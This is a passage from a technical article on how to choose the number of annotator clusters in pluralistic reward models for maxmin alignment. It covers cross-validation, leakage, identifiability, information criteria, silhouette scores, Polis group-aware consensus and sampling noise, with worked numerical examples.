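In *PAL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) used accuracy instead of likelihood to measure how much the choice of test can matter. Their reward model represents each person as a weighted blend of K prototypes. They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, with labels altered so that a majority of users preferred longer summaries and a minority preferred shorter ones. They compared it with two versions of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

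| Accuracy reported by Chen and colleagues (%) | Seen users | Unseen users |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO, one model for everybody | 58.9 | 55.4 |
| Personalized DPO, K = 5 | 91.1 | 54.6 |
| PAL, K = 2 | 92.8 | 91.6 |

Personalized DPO with five clusters beats the single model by 32 points on seen users but does slightly worse than it on unseen users. This is probably due more to its design, which treats all unseen users alike, than to the number of clusters. Still, a developer who tested only on seen users would have missed the problem. PAL's figure for unseen users comes from an intermediate test, in which each new person supplies ten comparisons to estimate their blend and the model then predicts their other comparisons.

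### Running the cross-validation

A single split wastes data and depends on luck, so developers normally use cross-validation, which holds out each part of the data in turn. For the unseen-annotator version, it works like this:

1. Divide the annotators into, say, five equal groups.
2. Leave out one group and fit the model to the other four, once for every candidate K. Start each fit from several random points and keep the result with the highest training likelihood.
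3. Calculate the log-likelihood of each left-out annotator's comparisons. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every group has had its turn.
4. To compare two values of K, subtract one log-likelihood from the other for each annotator. Average these differences, and divide their standard deviation by the square root of the number of annotators to get a standard error.
5. Find the K with the highest average, then choose the smallest K that falls short of it by no more than one standard error.

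For the seen-annotator version, developers divide each person's comparisons into five parts instead.

Expectation-maximization is sensitive to its starting point, as Chidambaram and colleagues warn, so with only one start for each K, K = 4 could lose to K = 3 just because its run ended in a poor fit. Some annotators are hard to predict whatever K is, and taking differences within each annotator removes most of that variation. The unit for the standard error is the annotator, because one person's choices are not independent evidence about the number of clusters.

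Step 5 is the one-standard-error rule, which favors the simpler model when two models' held-out likelihoods are too close to distinguish. This is a sensible default for prediction but more questionable for a maxmin objective, because a small group gets its own cluster only when the data clearly support it. A developer who worries more about missing a minority than about creating a spurious one could take the largest K within one standard error and accept noisier cluster rewards.

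#### Leakage

This method fails if information about the test data leaks into training. One such leak occurs when developers calculate an annotator's γ from comparisons that include the test ones, because the model then in effect chooses a cluster after seeing the answers. For example, if two meaningless clusters assign probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to the same choice, picking the better one afterwards always yields 0.6. That is 0.18 nats better than a coin flip, although the clusters predict nothing. More clusters give more chances to do this, so the leak biases the choice of K upward.

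Leakage can also occur through prompts. If the same prompt and responses appear in both the training and held-out data, a reward model can memorize which response people liked. Chen and colleagues found this problem in Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of preferences between AI-generated images, where 58% of the second version's test examples also occur in the first version's training or validation data. A PAL model trained on the first version scored 79.3% on the overlapping examples and 70.0% on the others. When they trained it on the second version, it scored 68.7% on the overlapping examples and 70.5% on the others, so the overlapping examples were not inherently easier.

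Rewording a prompt only partly solves this. One of Chidambaram and colleagues' two datasets simulates annotators from opinion polls in four countries. For it, they wrote eleven wordings of each question, trained on eight, and kept three for validation and testing. They tested new users on the same questions, so good predictions there don't show that the clusters would predict opinions on other subjects. The strictest design holds out both people and prompts, and scores only the held-out people on the held-out prompts. This leaves much less data for testing. If a fifth of each is held out and prompts are assigned at random, each round trains on about 64% of the comparisons and tests on about 4%.

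### What data can reveal clusters at all

Held-out likelihood can distinguish between models only if their predictions differ. A mixture is identifiable if no other set of rewards and mixing weights implies the same choice probabilities. Without identifiability, two values of K can have the same held-out likelihood no matter how many annotators take part.

Chidambaram and colleagues give a simple case in which every annotator makes a single comparison. Suppose half of them gain 2 units of reward from a joking response instead of a serious one, and the other half lose 2. The probability that a random annotator chooses the joke is

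$$0.5\,\sigma(2) + 0.5\,\sigma(-2) = 0.5$$

If two halves of a population are opposed in the same way on every pair of responses, they produce evenly split labels, as one cluster of completely indifferent people would. K = 1 and K = 2 then have equal held-out likelihoods, and the one-standard-error rule picks K = 1 even though the population is evenly divided.

A second comparison from each person breaks the tie. If each annotator judges two such pairs, people in the opposed groups make the same kind of choice both times with probability 0.79, compared with 0.5 for indifferent people. The information about clusters is in the correlation between one person's choices, and developers lose it if they discard annotator identities. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* formalizes this point by proving that, without annotator information, no M-estimator (a broad class that includes maximum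 likelihood) can consistently estimate the variance of a reward difference across users.

#### When single comparisons are enough

Exact ties are rare if there are only two groups. In *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved that a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models over at least five items is generically identifiable from single comparisons. "Generically" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost never be among them. The even split between exact opposites is one of the exceptions.

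Four items are too few because each pair of items supplies one probability, and there are more unknowns than pairs. Two groups ranking four items have three reward differences each, plus a mixing weight, for a total of seven unknowns, but four items form only six pairs. Five items give nine unknowns and ten pairs. By the same count, K groups need at least 2K + 1 items, so five clusters would need at least eleven responses to the same prompt, with comparisons between all of them. This is a minimum, and the proof by Zhang and colleagues covers only two groups. The proof also assumes that the choice probabilities are known exactly, so a population close to one of the exceptions could still need an enormous sample.

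Many preference datasets have only two responses per prompt. Single comparisons in these datasets can reveal clusters only under assumptions about how rewards carry over from one prompt to another.

#### Binary and ternary choices

Chidambaram and colleagues let annotators' preferences follow any distribution instead of falling into two groups, and assume that rewards are linear in known features of a response. They use an example of exactly opposite preferences to prove that one binary comparison from each person cannot identify the distribution, even with infinitely many people. They then apply a 2012 theorem from econometrics, which implies that one choice among three responses from each person is enough if the responses are varied, preferences are independent of which responses people see, and the distribution does not have very heavy tails.

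Adding a neutral response to the joke example shows how a third option helps. If the joking, neutral and serious responses have rewards of 2, 0 and −2 for half the annotators and −2, 0 and 2 for the other half, the population as a whole chooses the joking and serious responses 44% of the time each and the neutral response 12% of the time. Indifferent people would choose each response a third of the time.

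They tested this with three simulated personalities. Two were exact opposites, with 30% of users each, and the third had the remaining 40%. Each user made one choice. For the two opposed types, the best policy's accuracy rose from 51.5% and 55.0% with binary choices to 58.4% for both with ternary choices. For the third type, it fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%. Training on the true labels gave 76.0% and 77.3% for the opposed types, so ternary choices closed only a modest part of the gap. Identifiability concerns what can be learned from unlimited data, whereas this test had a finite number of users.

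The paper's subtitle, *The Necessity of Ternary Preferences*, is therefore stronger than the paper's result. Chidambaram and colleagues show that many varied binary comparisons from one person also suffice. They consider this impractical for a large reward model, because the number of comparisons needed grows with the number of parameters. But that is the number needed to learn a person's entire reward function from their own data. Clustering needs fewer comparisons from each person, because members of a cluster pool their comparisons and each record only has to indicate which cluster fits. Developers who use annotator records, as *MaxMin-RLHF* requires, can reasonably keep binary comparisons if the records are long enough.

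Not all disagreement comes from clusters, however. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether it reflects lasting differences between people or indifference hidden by a forced choice. Someone who finds two responses equally good but has to pick one will look like a dissenter about half the time. Letting annotators mark a tie or "no preference" would help separate indifference from lasting differences.

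### Small clusters and the minimum

Even when the data can reveal a cluster, it may be too small to affect an average. Suppose that a cluster holds 2% of annotators, and that giving it its own reward raises held-out log-likelihood by 2 nats per member and changes nothing for anyone else. The average gain is

$$0.02 \times 2 = 0.04 \text{ nats}$$

If a cluster contains 2% of annotators, a test set of 50 annotators has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of including none of its members, and then the measured gain is zero. A 95% chance of including at least one member requires 149 test annotators. Chakraborty and colleagues used datasets with 60 training users each, so each dataset would contain about one member of such a cluster.

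The expected gain is also hard to distinguish from sampling error. The gain is 2 nats for a few annotators and 0 for the rest, so its standard deviation across annotators is 0.28 nats. With 50 annotators, the standard error is about 0.04 nats, as large as the expected gain. If random differences between the fits also move each annotator's log-likelihood by about half a nat, it takes roughly 200 test annotators for the expected gain to reach one standard error and roughly 800 for it to reach two.

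A gain of 0.07 nats for each member of a cluster with 60% of annotators would raise the average slightly more, by 0.042. Refining the model of the majority therefore scores slightly higher on held-out likelihood than recognizing the small group. Held-out likelihood weights each cluster by its size, but the egalitarian objective takes the minimum utility across clusters regardless of size, so a difference too small to detect in the average can determine whose utility the policy maximizes.

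Developers can recover some of this information by looking at each annotator's difference in held-out log-likelihood before averaging. If a few annotators gain several nats each while many gain nothing, that would suggest a small cluster that doesn't show up in the average. The cluster would still need enough members to learn a reward from, and enough data from each member to rule out luck.

### How recent reward models set K

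In practice, researchers tend to set K by hand or by accuracy. Chen and colleagues say that cross-validation can control the number of prototypes in PAL, and their simulations support this when the true number is known. With 100 simulated users from three groups, accuracy was 72.2% for K = 1, 84.0% for K = 2 and 91.3% for K = 3. On the altered Reddit data, which had two groups, adding a second prototype raised accuracy from 60.0% to 92.8%. For the Pick-a-Pic images they set K = 1, on the grounds that the labelers had followed strict rubrics. A low K chosen from such data is evidence about the rubric, and the same people might disagree a great deal if they could use their own criteria.

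They also prove an upper bound on PAL's extra error for unseen users. One of its terms is proportional to the square root of K/*m*, where K is the number of prototypes and *m* is the number of comparisons from each person. If K doubles, *m* must also double to keep that term the same.

Chidambaram and colleagues chose K using validation users from each simulated group. Accuracy showed no trend, so they relied on the reward margin, which measures how strongly a policy favors the response that the user chose. The margin peaked at K = 4 or rose only slightly afterwards, and they used four clusters for both datasets. Four matches the number of countries in one dataset, but the other had three personality types. For each group they counted only the policy with the largest margin, and this maximum tends to grow as more policies are added.

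*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) treats K as a hyperparameter. Its model has K reward functions, called heads, and a network that sets each head's weight for a given prompt. The experiments used ten heads on RPR, a dataset labeled for nine qualities such as humor and factual accuracy, and five on HelpSteer2, which is labeled for five qualities. The best heads for each quality had an average accuracy of 92.1% on RPR and 81.1% on HelpSteer2, compared with 65.9% and 76.3% for a single reward function. On RPR, accuracy was lower at K = 1 and K = 5 and stable at higher values.

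Shen and colleagues conclude that too large a K is relatively harmless, because redundant heads tend to get low weights. They find that it makes the weighting network harder to train, and suggest merging heads whose predictions on held-out data are highly correlated. But their test was unlikely to show harm from extra heads, since it scored only the best head for each quality, on as few as 53 comparisons. Their conclusion also wouldn't carry over to a maxmin objective, which ignores the weights. A badly fitted head that almost never affects a prediction could still have the lowest reward and determine the policy. MiCRo's heads also don't represent groups of annotators. The model assigns each comparison to a hidden group separately, so one person's choices can be spread over several heads. Maximizing the minimum reward across heads would therefore protect the least satisfied criterion rather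 than the worst-off people.

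## Information criteria and cluster separation scores

Cross-validation requires several fits for every candidate K, and each fit leaves out data that could have improved the cluster rewards. With information criteria, developers instead fit the model once for each K, using all the data, and then penalize its log-likelihood for the number of parameters.

### Three criteria with different aims

Let ℓ_K be the highest log-likelihood that a mixture of K clusters reaches on the training data, v_K its number of free parameters, and *n* the sample size. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) and the integrated completed likelihood (ICL) are

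$$\text{AIC}(K) = \ell_K - v_K$$

$$\text{BIC}(K) = \ell_K - \frac{v_K}{2}\log n$$

$$\text{ICL}(K) = \text{BIC}(K) + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \gamma_{i,k}\log\gamma_{i,k}$$

Here γ is each annotator's degree of membership in each cluster, as in soft assignment. Developers pick the K with the highest score. Many textbooks multiply AIC and BIC by −2, in which case developers pick the K with the lowest score.

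AIC estimates how well a model predicts new data. For a well-behaved model, the training log-likelihood overstates the log-likelihood of an equally large new sample by about one nat per parameter, and AIC subtracts that excess. It therefore estimates roughly the same quantity as held-out likelihood on unseen annotators.

BIC approximates the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over a prior distribution on the model's parameters. If one of the candidate models is true, then under suitable conditions BIC almost certainly selects it once the sample is large enough.

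ICL favors well-separated clusters. Its last term is never positive, and it equals zero only if every annotator belongs to one cluster with certainty. The annotator from the first section, who has a 58% probability of belonging to cluster 1, would lower the score by 0.68 nats, almost the maximum of 0.69 for two clusters.

Celeux, Frühwirth-Schnatter and Robert (2018), in *Model Selection for Mixture Models*, compare BIC and ICL on 272 eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser, which form two obvious groups when plotted by duration and waiting time. ICL clearly selects two clusters. BIC selects three by a small margin, because one of the two groups doesn't quite have the bell shape that the model assumes, and a third cluster improves the fit. ICL can fail to separate real groups that overlap. *Estimation and Model Selection for Model-Based Clustering with the Conditional Classification Likelihood*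 (2012) argues that this is not a defect, since a useful number of classes can differ from the true number of mixture components. It could be a defect for a maxmin objective, because a minority merged with an overlapping group would no longer have its own term in the minimum.

### The smallest cluster each criterion will add

Suppose that 1,000 annotators make 20 comparisons each among 51 responses to one prompt. Each cluster then has 50 free rewards, one fewer than the number of responses, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. K clusters also have K − 1 free mixing weights, which gives

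$$v_K = 50K + (K - 1) = 51K - 1$$

Each additional cluster therefore costs 51 parameters. Let the new cluster contain a share *s* of the N annotators, and let it raise the total log-likelihood by *g* nats per member, after subtracting any losses for other people. A criterion supports the new cluster if N*sg* exceeds the extra penalty, so the smallest share is

$$s_{\min} = \frac{\text{extra penalty}}{N g}$$

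With a net gain of 2 nats per member, the thresholds are as follows.

| Criterion | Extra penalty (nats) | Smallest share | Smallest number of members |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 51 | 2.6% | 26 |
| BIC, counting 1,000 annotators | 176 | 8.8% | 89 |
| BIC, counting 20,000 comparisons | 253 | 12.6% | 127 |

A minority of 5% would get its own cluster under AIC, but under either version of BIC its members would stay in a larger cluster. The choice of penalty therefore determines which minorities count separately in the egalitarian objective's minimum over clusters.

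ICL has no single threshold for accepting a new cluster because its penalty depends on how clear the memberships are. If the new cluster left a 2% doubt about where each of the 1,000 annotators belongs, the entropy term would add 98 nats to the penalty. With the number of annotators as the sample size, the smallest share of annotators a new cluster would need to be selected would then rise from 8.8% to 13.7%.

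A small cluster's low mixing weight offsets part of the gain from its new reward, as it does with held-out likelihood on unseen annotators. For a net gain of 2 nats, the new reward must raise the log-likelihood of a member's record by about 6.6 nats if the cluster has 2.6% of annotators, and by 5.0 nats if it has 12.6%.

These thresholds depend on how much data the developers collected. With the number of annotators as the sample size, BIC would support a separate cluster for the 5% minority once there were about 1,930 annotators, even though the minority itself had not changed. With 10,000 annotators, the smallest minority to get its own cluster would be about 1.2% of annotators under BIC and 0.26% under AIC.

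In the ten-annotator example, the sample size used in BIC can change which answer the policy gives. Going from K = 2 to K = 3 separates the lone annotator from the pair and adds three parameters: two rewards and a mixing weight. If everyone judges each pair of answers twice, the expected gain in log-likelihood is about 4.0 nats. The penalty is 3 nats for AIC, 3.5 for BIC with a sample size of ten annotators, and 6.1 for BIC with a sample size of 60 comparisons. Developers who count comparisons would therefore keep two clusters. The policy would then give answer B, and the lone annotator would get a utility of 1 instead of 4.5.

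### What counts as the sample size

Gideon Schwarz derived BIC in 1978 for independent observations. One annotator's comparisons are not independent of each other, so it is unclear whether BIC's *n* should be the number of annotators or the number of comparisons.

Statistical packages differ in which sample size they use to compute the Bayesian information criterion. According to *Bayesian Information Criterion for Linear Mixed-effects Models* (2021), the R package lme4 and the MIXED procedure in SPSS count all observations, while Monolix and the NLMIXED procedure in SAS count subjects. Cho, Wu and Naveiras (2022), in *The Effective Sample Size in Bayesian Information Criterion*, found that textbooks disagree too.

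Cho and colleagues derived the penalty for data with two levels, such as pupils within schools. The relevant sample size is the number of schools when an effect varies from school to school, because extra pupils in the same schools add little information about its average. For a pupil-level effect that is the same in every school, it is the number of pupils, since each one adds information about the effect.

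Their proof covers linear models, but the reasoning plausibly extends to annotators. Real people in a cluster surely vary around a typical reward function, so counting annotators is more accurate than counting comparisons. Counting comparisons would be right for the reward parameters if all members had exactly the same reward function. This favors the 8.8% threshold over the 12.6% one.

Even the 8.8% threshold may be too high. BIC uses the same *n* for every parameter, but only a cluster's own members provide information about its reward. This doesn't affect which model BIC selects in very large samples, but it does with 1,000 annotators. Using the number of members as the sample size for the 50 new rewards would lower the threshold to about 5%.

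### Why the standard justifications weaken

#### Mixtures are not regular models

BIC's derivation assumes that estimates of every parameter become more precise as the sample grows. This assumption fails when a mixture has more clusters than necessary. An extra cluster can have zero weight, in which case any reward for it fits the data equally well, or it can duplicate another cluster, in which case any split of their combined weight does.

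Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, show the effect with a mixture of two normal distributions with three unknown parameters. They plotted twice the log ratio of the marginal likelihood to the likelihood under the true distribution against the logarithm of the sample size. BIC's parameter count predicts a slope of −3. In simulations, the slope was −2.98 when the data came from two components, but −1.62 when they came from one, close to the −1.5 that a more exact theory predicts. The usual penalty is therefore about twice as large as it should be when the second component is unnecessary.

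This is circular because the right penalty depends on the true number of components, which is what developers are trying to find. Drton and Plummer's singular BIC addresses the problem by averaging over the possible penalties in a way that depends on the data. The problem alone is not a reason to abandon ordinary BIC. Celeux and colleagues report that ordinary BIC still finds the true number of components in large samples if the component densities are bounded. Choice probabilities meet this condition because they can never exceed 1.

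Large-sample results are a weak guide when there are only a few hundred annotators. In simulations with mixture models of count data, *A right-truncated Poisson mixture model for analyzing count data* (2025) found that BIC tended to select too few components in small samples, where AIC was more accurate. As samples grew, AIC increasingly selected too many.

#### Neural reward models have no clear parameter count

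The count of 51 parameters assumes that each response has its own reward. Real reward models have millions or billions of parameters, and developers often start from a pretrained network, change only some of its parameters, or stop training early. The number of parameters is then a poor measure of how easily the model can fit noise.

Counting every parameter in a reward model gives absurd results. A model that treats all 20,000 comparisons as coin flips has a log-likelihood of about −13,863 nats, and a perfect model has a log-likelihood of zero. AIC would therefore rank any reward model with more than 13,863 parameters below coin flipping, even with K = 1. Counting only the final layer doesn't help much. If each cluster had its own linear reward on 4,096 features from a shared network, a cluster in the example would need to contain about 205% of the annotators before AIC favored adding it.

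The slope heuristic, which Celeux and colleagues describe, estimates the penalty from the data. Developers plot the training log-likelihood against model size and look for a straight-line rise at the high end, presumably where extra clusters are fitting noise. They then set the penalty at twice that slope. If each extra cluster beyond the sixth raised the log-likelihood by 40 nats, the penalty would be 80 nats per cluster, and the smallest share in the example would be 4%. The method doesn't require an exact parameter count as long as complexity grows in proportion to K, but it works only if the plot does become straight.

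#### More data can keep adding clusters

The third problem is the most serious for real annotators. The true number of clusters is well defined only if people fall into K groups whose members share the same reward function. If the groups are only approximations, extra clusters can always improve the fit a little, and a large enough sample will justify adding them.

Suppose that splitting the majority cluster captures a slight difference in taste and raises the log-likelihood by an average of 0.03 nats per annotator across all clusters. The split improves AIC once there are more than 1,700 annotators. If the sample size is the number of annotators, the split also improves BIC above about 7,600, because the total gain grows in proportion to the sample size while BIC's penalty grows only with its logarithm. Celeux and colleagues note that on real data BIC often selects a large number of components,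 or even the largest number available.

Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, studied Bayesian methods that give each possible number of clusters, K, a probability. They assumed that the true distribution is not a finite mixture of the kind the model uses, but that such mixtures can approximate it arbitrarily closely. Under mild further conditions, they proved that the probability of any particular K goes to zero as the data grow. If the model has an upper limit on K, the probability typically concentrates at that limit.

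Their simulations fitted mixtures of normal distributions to between 50 and 10,000 data points. When the data came from two normal distributions, the estimated number of components settled at two. When the data came from two Laplace distributions, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails, the estimate kept rising as the sample grew. It also rose when only 1% of the data came from a Laplace distribution and the rest from the correct model. With gene expression data from mouse brain cells, the estimate matched the accepted number of cell types in a sample of 100 cells, then kept rising as the sample grew toward 3,008.

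The theorem doesn't apply directly to a fixed questionnaire. Twenty binary comparisons have about a million possible patterns of answers, and a finite number of clusters can exactly reproduce any distribution over those patterns. But that number could be enormous, so the selected K could still rise with every new batch of annotators. Developers can test for this by selecting K on a quarter of their annotators, then half, then all. If K keeps rising, it reflects the size of the dataset as much as the differences among annotators.

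### Priors over the number of clusters

Developers can treat K as unknown and give it a prior distribution, the probability of each value before seeing the data, instead of scoring each K separately. A mixture of finite mixtures draws K from this prior, then draws the mixing weights and each cluster's parameters, and then assigns people to clusters. Fitting the model gives a posterior distribution, the probability of each K given the data.

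Pearce and Erosheva (2023), in *Modeling Preferences*, applied this method to a grant panel in which 17 reviewers rated 25 proposals and ranked their top six. They gave K − 1 a Poisson prior with mean λ = 1, so the expected K under the prior was 2. The posterior strongly supported two clusters, one with 16 reviewers and one with a single reviewer. Unlike a test on unseen people, this model could support a cluster of one because it had a long record for each reviewer.

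Pearce and Erosheva leave it to the funding agency whether to consider the dissenting reviewer's preferences separately or rely on the other 16 alone. A maxmin objective would remove that choice, because it treats the one reviewer's class and the class of 16 equally. The estimates for the single reviewer were also very uncertain, as expected with so little data.

Pearce and Erosheva also fitted the model to the sushi preferences of 5,000 Japanese adults. With λ = 7, which gives an expected K of 8, they found eight classes, ranging from 5% to 20% of respondents. In both applications, the number of classes they found equals the prior mean of K. This could be a coincidence, especially with 5,000 respondents, but it is a good reason to repeat such an analysis with other priors. They say that the choice of λ depends heavily on context.

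A prior has the advantage of making an assumption about K explicit. But it expresses a belief about how many groups exist, and developers who raise λ to protect small groups are using it to express a moral preference. The theorem by Cai and colleagues also covers models with such priors, so a prior does not stop K from growing when the clusters are only approximations.

### Silhouette scores and welfare

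Some methods choose K without a likelihood, by measuring how far apart the clusters are. The best known measure is the silhouette score. For person *i*, let *a_i* be the average distance to the other members of their own cluster, and *b_i* the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Then

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

A person's silhouette score is close to 1 if they are much nearer to their own cluster than to any other, and negative if another cluster is nearer. Developers average the scores over everybody and choose the K with the highest average. The score is undefined at K = 1, where there is no other cluster, so this method always selects at least two clusters. Someone alone in a cluster scores 0 by convention, so the average is also 0 at K = N.

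With straight-line distance between people's utilities for the three answers, the average silhouette in the ten-annotator example is 0.85 for K = 2 and 0.90 for K = 3. The method therefore picks three clusters, which happens to protect the lone annotator. But the average rises only because each member of the pair goes from 0.62 to 1, while the lone annotator's score falls from 0.29 to 0.

More basically, separation scores don't measure how much is at stake for each group. Dividing every utility in the example by 100 would leave all the silhouettes unchanged, even though the policy's choice of answer would then hardly matter to anyone. A group with a great deal at stake can also be poorly separated. The low-income students in the Pell Grant example might agree with everyone else about tone, length and most other advice, so they would be close to the majority when averaged over many responses.

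### Polis and Collective Constitutional AI

The deliberation platform Polis uses silhouettes to choose the number of groups. Participants vote agree, disagree or pass on short statements, many of which other participants wrote. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how the software then finds opinion groups:

1. Put the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and fill each gap with the statement's average vote.
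2. Reduce the table to a two-dimensional map with principal components analysis, which finds the directions in which votes vary most.
3. Group nearby participants with K-means, a hard-assignment clustering algorithm, for each K from 2 to 5.
4. Choose the K with the best silhouette, but change the reported number only after a new K has won at least four times in a row.

Step 2 can hide a small group before the clustering begins, because disagreements that involve few people contribute little to the two main directions.

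The number of groups Polis reports also depends on the order in which votes arrive, because Polis starts each update from the previous one. Gelauff (2026) explains this in *It Takes Three to Converse*, a study of 119 Polis conversations. Polis reported two groups, the minimum, in about three quarters of the conversations with a recorded number. When Gelauff recalculated the number from the final votes alone, it rose in 33 of 112 conversations and fell in 9. Gelauff does not claim that the new numbers are more correct. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a Taiwanese consultation on AI regulation in which Polis reported five groups, the maximum.

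The number matters because Polis uses the groups to rank statements by "group-aware consensus". For each group it estimates the probability that a member agrees, and it multiplies the results:

$$C = \prod_{g=1}^{K} \frac{1 + \text{agree votes in group } g}{2 + \text{all votes in group } g}$$

The product is meant to protect minorities, since a low probability in any group lowers it. As with the maxmin objective, each group counts equally regardless of its size.

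*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, used group-aware consensus to choose principles for a language model. About 1,000 US adults voted on statements about what rules an AI chatbot should follow, of which 275 remained after moderation. Polis's method divided the voters into two opinion groups. Huang and colleagues ranked the statements by group-aware consensus and kept the highest-scoring ones until they had 95 distinct ideas, to match the number in Anthropic's existing list of principles. The resulting cutoff was 0.723, slightly above the median score of 0.70. They then trained a model on this constitution.

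The same votes would have produced different scores with a different number of groups. Ignoring the small constants in the formula, splitting a group can never raise the product, by the same refinement argument as for the lowest cluster mean. Even if all the parts have the same rate of agreement, each additional part multiplies the score by another probability, which lowers it unless the group was unanimous.

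| Number of groups | Score if 90% of every group agrees | Agreement each group needs to reach 0.723 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 85.0% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 89.8% |
| 4 | 0.66 | 92.2% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 93.7% |

Huang and colleagues would still have kept 95 ideas, so a general fall in scores would have lowered the cutoff too. An extra group would have changed the selection only if it changed how the statements ranked. Suppose 86% of every group agrees with statement X, while 95% of one group and 80% of the other agree with statement Y. With two groups, Y scores 0.76 and X scores 0.74. Now suppose the second group splits into equal halves, of which 95% and 65% agree with Y. Y's score falls to 0.59 and X's to 0.64, so X overtakes Y. The split exposes the lower agreement in one half, which the 80% average had hidden.

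The constants in the formula add a penalty for small groups. Participants cast 34 votes each on average, so a group of 50 people might have cast about six votes on a typical statement. Even if all six agreed, the estimate would be 7/8, which would lower the statement's score by an eighth. The penalty varies with how many members of the group happened to see each statement, so it adds noise to the ranking.

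The number of groups probably had a modest effect on this constitution. Huang and colleagues measured polarization on a scale from 0, where all votes go one way, to 1, where votes split evenly between agreement and disagreement. The median statement scored 0.25. Most of the popular statements would probably have stayed in the constitution with three or four groups. Statements near the cutoff with a dissenting subgroup were the most likely to enter or leave it.

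Taking the minimum across groups instead of the product would make the scores less sensitive to K. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) measures consensus on a statement as the lowest approval share in any group. By this measure, statement X scores 86% regardless of the number of groups, while Y falls from 80% to 65% when the second group splits.

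## Noise and incomparable scales when the minimum is taken over many clusters

The minimum across clusters is the lowest estimate, which can be low because that cluster is badly off or because of sampling error. Raising the number of clusters, K, gives sampling error more influence, since each cluster's reward is estimated from fewer comparisons and more estimates could be lowest by chance.

### The lowest of many estimates

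Suppose developers estimate each cluster's utility under a policy, and each estimate is right on average. The lowest estimate will still tend to be below the true minimum, because it can never exceed the estimate for the truly worst-off cluster, and it is lower whenever errors put another cluster's estimate below that one.

To see how large this bias can be, suppose that a policy gives all 1,000 annotators exactly the same utility *U*, and that the estimate for one annotator has a standard error σ of 2. Developers divide the annotators into K equal clusters without regard to the errors, which are independent and normally distributed. The expected value of the lowest cluster estimate is then

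$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_k \hat U_k\big] = U - c_K \, \sigma \sqrt{\frac{K}{N}}$$

Here σ√(K/N) is the standard error of one cluster's mean, and *c_K* is the average value of the largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution.

| K | Members per cluster | Standard error of a cluster mean | c_K | Expected gap below the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.20 | 1.54 | 0.31 |
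| 100 | 10 | 0.63 | 2.51 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.00 | 3.24 | 6.5 |

The true minimum is *U* for every K, so the whole gap is error. Developers would need about 440 times as many comparisons from each person to shrink the gap at K = 1,000 to its size at K = 10.

The error could be larger for real clusters, because clustering algorithms group people using the same choices that contain the errors. In the extreme case, developers would sort the 1,000 annotators by estimated utility and cut the list into ten clusters. The lowest cluster would then appear 3.5 units below its true utility instead of 0.31, because sorting groups people with similar errors, which no longer cancel. Developers can avoid this by forming the clusters from some of each person's choices and fitting the rewards to the rest.

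### Training on the error

Errors lower the minimum more for policies that are harder to evaluate, and this can change which policy wins. Suppose policy X gives everybody a utility of 5, and its standard error with 1,000 clusters is 2, as in the table. Policy Y gives everybody 4, but its standard error is 1 because annotators have compared responses like Y's more often. With 100 clusters, the lowest estimates average 3.4 for X and 3.2 for Y, so X usually wins. With 1,000 clusters, they average −1.5 for X and 0.8 for Y, so developers will usually choose Y, although it is worse for every annotator.

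Noise also hides real disadvantage. Suppose ten of the 1,000 annotators get 3 units less than everybody else. If K = 100 and these ten people form one cluster, their cluster has the lowest estimate about 98% of the time. If instead only one annotator gets 3 units less and K = 1,000, that person has the lowest estimate only about 5% of the time. Otherwise, the maxmin objective gives priority to somebody who is no worse off than the rest. More policy training doesn't help, because the errors are fixed in the reward functions before it begins.

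The same sensitivity makes a minimum easy to manipulate. In an example from Park and colleagues, annotators report their preferences between two answers as probabilities. All but one report 20% for the first answer and 80% for the second, while the last annotator's true view is 60% and 40%. The rule takes the lowest probability for each answer and rescales the two to add up to 1. If the last annotator reports honestly, the first answer gets 33%. If they exaggerate and report 87% and 13%, it gets the 60% they wanted, regardless of how many other annotators there are. Under simple averaging with 1,000 annotators, the same exaggeration would move the result by less than 0.03 percentage points.

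### Inconsistent annotators

Careless annotators can distort the minimum without any strategy. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 annotators pick at random, and each makes five comparisons between a long and a short response. By chance, one in sixteen of them, or about three people, will pick the same length all five times and seem to have a firm preference about length when they have none. One such record has little effect in a cluster of 100 people, but with K = N it is its own cluster and counts as much as any other in the minimum.

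Aggregate choices can't show how common this is. If 30% of choices go against the majority, it could be that 30% of people always disagree, or that 60% are indifferent and pick at random while the other 40% always side with the majority. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* examines this ambiguity. It matters more for a maxmin objective than for an average, because a group of dissenters deserves its own cluster, while indifferent people lose little from any answer.

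A simple check is to show each annotator some pairs twice. With twenty repeated pairs, someone who picks at random will match their earlier choice about ten times, while someone whose rewards differ by 2 on every pair will match it about sixteen times. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats the comparison protocol, the instructions to annotators and the set of responses as a form of ballot design, which could naturally include repeated pairs. Repeated pairs would not distinguish carelessness from indifference between the responses, since both produce random choices.

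### An experiment with one, two, three and five clusters

Aouad and colleagues tested how K affects the accuracy of learned rewards, using the 200 simulated personas, or digital twins, mentioned earlier. GPT-4o-mini, prompted with a summary of each persona's survey answers, gave the probability that the persona would prefer one response to another. The responses came from 43,834 pairs in a dataset that Anthropic collected to train helpful assistants. They used these probabilities to fit a true utility function with 2,880 parameters for each persona.

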